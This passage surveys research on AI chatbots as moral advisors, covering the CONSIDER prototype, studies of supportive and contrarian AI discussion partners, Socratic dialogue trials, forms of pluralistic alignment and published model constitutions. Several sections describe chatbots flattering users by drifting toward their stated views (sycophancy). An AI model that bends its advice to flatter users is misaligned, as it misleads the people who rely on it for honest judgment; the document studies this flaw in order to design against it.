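If the woman had to say what she thought before the chatbot replied, she would have to do some reasoning even if she then asked for a verdict. The philosophers' Socratic assistant begins this way. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a working prototype of this idea for polarising subjects such as abortion, immigration and war.

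The user first picks a specific aspect of a subject. An AI agent then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to confirm or correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including this person's core values and main reason for rejecting her view. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which commitments should take priority. Afterwards, other agents analyse the conversation and show her where the two positions overlapped, which moral considerations came up, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

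Hohnen-Ford and colleagues split the work between agents because of sycophancy. If a single chatbot improvised the opposing view, the user's wording would gradually shape that view until it was too weak to challenge her. Any design that asks for the user's view first runs this risk. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' open-ended answers with the range of claims people had made about the same subjects, and found that the models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. Asking for the user's view gives her practice, but it can also lead the chatbot to flatter her. One way to avoid this is to use a separate agent whose opposing position is fixed.

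Another risk of the summary stage is that users who repeatedly approve a chatbot's neat account of their beliefs may start to think in the chatbot's vocabulary. Checking the summary only partly guards against this. Sixteen experts who tried CONSIDER in February 2026 raised concerns that people might come to prefer arguing with a machine because it is less awkward than arguing with a person, treat the exchange as a contest, or become more entrenched. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues present CONSIDER as preparation for conversations with other people and leave it to future trials to test whether it helps with them.

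### Supportive and contrarian partners

CONSIDER assumes that opposition makes people think. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) compared opposition with encouragement. In 93 online groups, 217 university students discussed whether to program a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger, sacrifice ten pedestrians, or leave the outcome to chance. In 31 groups, three students talked for ten minutes. In the other 62, two students talked with GPT-5, which posed as a third student. GPT-5 was supportive and looked for agreement in 29 of these groups, and was sceptical and questioned people's ideas in 33. Only about a quarter of the students in the groups with GPT-5 realised that an AI was present.

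On average, students gave a reason or a qualification for 86% of their claims with the supportive AI, 77% with the contrarian one and 76% with no AI. Only the supportive AI's advantage was statistically significant. Jin and colleagues suggest that students elaborated more with the supportive AI because they felt safe. Constant challenge, at least from a stranger in a short chat, did not significantly increase elaboration.

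Both AIs seem to have narrowed the discussion. Groups with an AI drifted between moral themes 27–36% less than groups without one. Jin and colleagues see this as better focus, which it would be in a seminar that keeps wandering off topic, but it could also mean that the students considered less. Group size may also explain some of the difference, because groups with an AI had two students instead of three and may simply have raised fewer themes. The researchers also report that the contrarian AI broadened the students' moral language a little, but the evidence for this is weak because the main sign was more talk of care, which was already by far the most common theme.

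About a fifth of students changed their decision after the discussion, with no significant difference between the three kinds of group. Each student then justified the decision alone, which is the closest the study came to testing skill without the AI. Students who had reasoned better in the discussion wrote slightly more complex justifications. After controlling for this, the researchers found no reliable effect of having had an AI in the group. A single ten-minute chat was unlikely to have a larger effect. The AI's identity was also hidden, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary chatbots, since people make more oracle requests when they know they are talking to an AI.

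### Socratic dialogue and extreme views

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports the largest trials of a questioning design, which involved 5,000 people. The AI asked participants to set out the arguments for their position on a contested US policy. In the first experiment, on gun regulation and mental health, this Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than did reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, or an AI that corrected their grammar.

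The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more to causes favored by the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change went beyond their answers on a rating scale. The effect was largest for abortion and among people who had been unsure of their views, were easily swayed by political leaders or rarely talked to members of the other party. After a month, only some of the effect remained, and it had hardly spread to topics the participants had not discussed.

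The comparison groups make this better evidence than the experiment by Teng and colleagues, because if extreme answers drifted towards the middle on their own, they would do so in every group. People who had the dialogue also felt as free to make up their own minds as those in the comparison groups. Analysis of the transcripts suggests that the dialogue worked by getting people to think more about other perspectives. Better arguments don't explain the effect. Considering other perspectives is part of moral skill, so the design may exercise that part without strengthening another, the ability to argue well.

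A Socratic chatbot that exercises people's reasoning can still make their views more alike. Suppose ten people hold views of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, which gives a variance of 2.8. If the chatbot moves only the two people at the ends, each one point toward the middle, the variance falls to 1.8, a drop of more than a third. The variance falls even if the chatbot told nobody what to think and the two people had good reasons to move.

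Whether that is a loss depends on why people moved. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to counting moderation as success for these tools. Someone whose rating on immigration goes from 7 to 4 after a short chat may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferred to an AI that sounded confident, and the rating doesn't show which. They add that some moral disagreements have no sensible midpoint, and that people with mild views can still despise one another. A better test of a Socratic design would be whether people can state the opposing case accurately and give better reasons for their own, wherever they end up on the scale.

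### Three forms of pluralism

Instead of relying on users to resist a shared influence, developers could build variety into the answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this. Each would treat the question about the colleague differently. Suppose that in a survey of the woman's country, 60% of people would have reported him, 30% would have spoken to him first and 10% would have said nothing. (The figures are invented.)

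| Form | What the model does | Its answer to her question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains the case for each of the three courses |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies | Reasons from loyalty, if she says that loyalty matters most to her |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Backs reporting for 60 in every 100 people who ask, speaking to him first for 30, and silence for 10 |

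The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They see advice as a natural use because presenting several judgments encourages people to deliberate. Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult. A generous definition makes weak positions look as strong as better ones, while a strict definition leaves out rare views that may later prove right. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. That would help with false balance, but telling the woman that 60% of people would have done the same might push her towards the majority view.

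Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion surveys much better than advice, and Sorensen and colleagues mainly intend it for such surveys. If an advisor used it, whether the woman heard that she had done wrong would depend on chance. It would also do little for variety among users. In the simple model of shared advice, assigning varied advisors at random preserved barely more variety than giving everybody the same advisor.

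A model's match with the overall population can also be misleading. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an answer. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall total of 50%, although it badly misrepresents both groups. If the groups were a country's religious and secular citizens, an AI advisor could match national opinion while giving religious users the answers typical of secular citizens, and vice versa.

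Tests suggest that current models are a long way from Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,208 people in the US about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means that the answers cover every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Political neutrality would not fix this, because a cautious, centrist reply may still leave out most of what people think. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that, in the same line of research, models with wider coverage tended to be somewhat less politically neutral.

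Training models to be helpful doesn't have to make value homogenization worse. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined the finding that models give less varied answers after this training. Much of the apparent loss occurred because the trained models left out irrelevant and unhelpful material and combined points previously spread over several replies into one long reply. Someone seeking advice will probably read only one reply, so she is better off if it contains several considerations.

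### Adapting to the user's values

Steerable pluralism is the form closest to a personal advisor, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as one kind of it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in the population. Personalization is still the most direct remedy for homogenization. In the simple model, people's views stay as varied as they were when each person's advisor shares that person's view.

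An advisor built from a person's past commitments can flatter her, and it may also keep her from developing beyond them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite the philosopher Leuenberger, who argues for this reason that people would develop more with a general advisor that exposes them to competing views.

An advisor could avoid both problems if it adapted its reasons to the user but not its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people would want one. In their study, 121 people from the US and UK completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. One concerned whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. For each dilemma, three AI advisors replied. If a participant valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

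| Advisor | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her values and the decision they favour | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her values | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, by a statistically significant margin. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't always want agreement. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't base the advisors on what participants themselves would have done, so some may have chosen this advisor because they agreed with its advice. The study also measured which advisor people would consult,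 not whether it made them reconsider.

The preference disappeared when participants imagined giving the advisors jobs. The share who refused all three advisors rose from 12% for consulting one about a task to 27% for letting one draft a message and 38% for letting one act on its own. People with more lopsided values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. If that holds in daily life, some of the people who add most to the variety of values in a society are also the least exposed to chatbots.

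An adviser that always recommended the opposite of the user's view would be a poor one. Its verdicts would depend on her view as completely as a flatterer's do, so she would learn nothing from them about who was right. The design is worth copying for how it uses her own values to make a case she hadn't considered and lets the conclusion follow from the facts.

### Several advisors that differ

A company could instead give each user several advisors with different outlooks. In a roughly similar system called Modular Pluralism, smaller models trained for particular communities each contribute a perspective, and another model combines these into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this system and tries to get the same breadth from a single small model by rewarding it during training for covering several perspectives.

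Separate advisors would help reduce both risks. A user who gets three conflicting answers has to judge between them, and no single outlook reaches everyone. Users would also be less likely to mistake one chatbot's confidence for settled opinion. The woman who reported her colleague might hear from one advisor that she owed her employer honesty, from another that she owed her colleague a warning, and from a third that the amount was too small to justify ruining him.

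However, the variety may be shallower than it looks. Even when Kim and colleagues asked for essays as different as possible, models produced far fewer distinct arguments than people had. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which tests how well models handle collections of opinions, found that they tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains. A panel built from one underlying model could therefore present three versions of the same opinion and count them as three opinions. Advisors from companies with different training data would be safer, though even those share several leanings.

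Three answers also take longer to read than one, and users can undo the design by always going to the advisor that agrees with them. If they do, different users will still get different advice, as they do with tailoring, but the advice will still flatter them. Combining the advisors' answers into a single reply keeps users from picking the one they agree with, but someone must again decide what goes into the reply.

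### Showing people their own use

The designs above change the chatbot, but people can also change how they use it if they know their current habits. Cheng and colleagues gave the 52 people who donated their chat histories a report showing their balance between "tell me what to think or do" and "help me work it out myself" requests, in each area of life and over time, with examples from their own messages. Most donors had misjudged their habits, so they couldn't have supplied this information themselves.

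When asked what they would change, 19 of the 52 donors said they would rely less on AI for answers. Of these, 16 planned to change how they made decisions, for example by trusting their instincts, and three planned to word their requests differently. Seven donors wanted to use AI more, and six wanted to change nothing. The donors were divided over whether the report had made them think more carefully about their AI use, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7.

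This approach addresses deskilling while still giving a verdict to anyone who wants one. It does almost nothing for variety, because a user who asks better questions may still get the same considerations as everyone else. It also requires software to read a person's most private messages, although Cheng and colleagues received only the labels, not the conversations. Most importantly, they recorded intentions on the day but didn't check whether anyone kept to them. People who resolve to exercise more after seeing a step count often don't, and the same may happen here.

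### The rules that developers publish

Most users never change a setting, so a developer's default matters more than any option it offers. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, gave short, precise rules for choosing between replies. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the rules came from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company published a new version, which is 79 pages long according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). *Living constitutions* describes the new version as emphasising broad values, such as wisdom and virtue, and favouring good judgment over rigid rules.

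Rules and judgment each have advantages for moral advice. Outsiders could easily check whether a model follows a rule such as "never say who was right in a personal quarrel" by sending it a thousand quarrels. But the rule would apply equally to an idle question and an emergency. A model that relies on judgment can in principle tell them apart, but nobody can predict from its constitution alone how often it will give a verdict. Someone has to measure that, as Cheng and colleagues did when they labelled models' replies. With either approach, one company's constitution shapes the advice that millions of people get, which is a reason to want several companies with different constitutions, even if one constitution is excellent.

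### When the remedies conflict

Tailoring a reply to the user's values conflicts with challenging the user, but a chatbot can do both if each applies to a different part of the reply. Suppose a woman asks about a quarrel with a colleague. If the chatbot knows that she is a Quaker, or that she puts loyalty first, it can use that knowledge to choose considerations that will mean something to her. It should not use it to decide whether she was right, or to leave out what her colleague would say. Developers could test whether a model tailors its verdicts by giving it the same quarrel from both sides and checking whether it tells each person that the other was wrong.

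Withholding a verdict is harder to defend when someone is in danger or has no time. The 19-year-old who had to decide whether to break his promise and ring his cousin's parents needed to be told to ring them immediately. If he had received only a list of considerations about promises, his cousin could have gone to meet a stranger alone. A frightened woman who asks whether her partner's behaviour is normal may likewise need to be told plainly that it is abuse. One of the donors in the oracle study asked AI for decisions mainly "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life". Practice at hard cases is most valuable at such moments, but mistakes also do the most harm then.

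A chatbot might decide whether to give a verdict by comparing the expected harms of giving and withholding it. Let p be the probability that a case is urgent, H the harm from withholding a verdict if it is, and c the harm from the practice a user loses by getting a verdict she didn't need. Giving the verdict is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p is above c/(c + H). If H is 50 times c, the threshold is about 2%, so the chatbot should answer directly even when the case is probably not urgent. For a teenager who asks for rulings ten times a day, each extra verdict may strengthen a damaging habit, which makes c larger. If H is then only five times c, the threshold rises to about 17%. This supports giving plain verdicts readily to occasional users and in apparent emergencies, and holding back more with people who constantly ask about small things.

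The chatbot could also give its advice first and have the user practice moral reasoning later. It could tell the young man to make the call and, the next day, ask him why he thinks the promise no longer bound him. But this works only if he returns to the conversation, and he has less reason to return once he has his answer.
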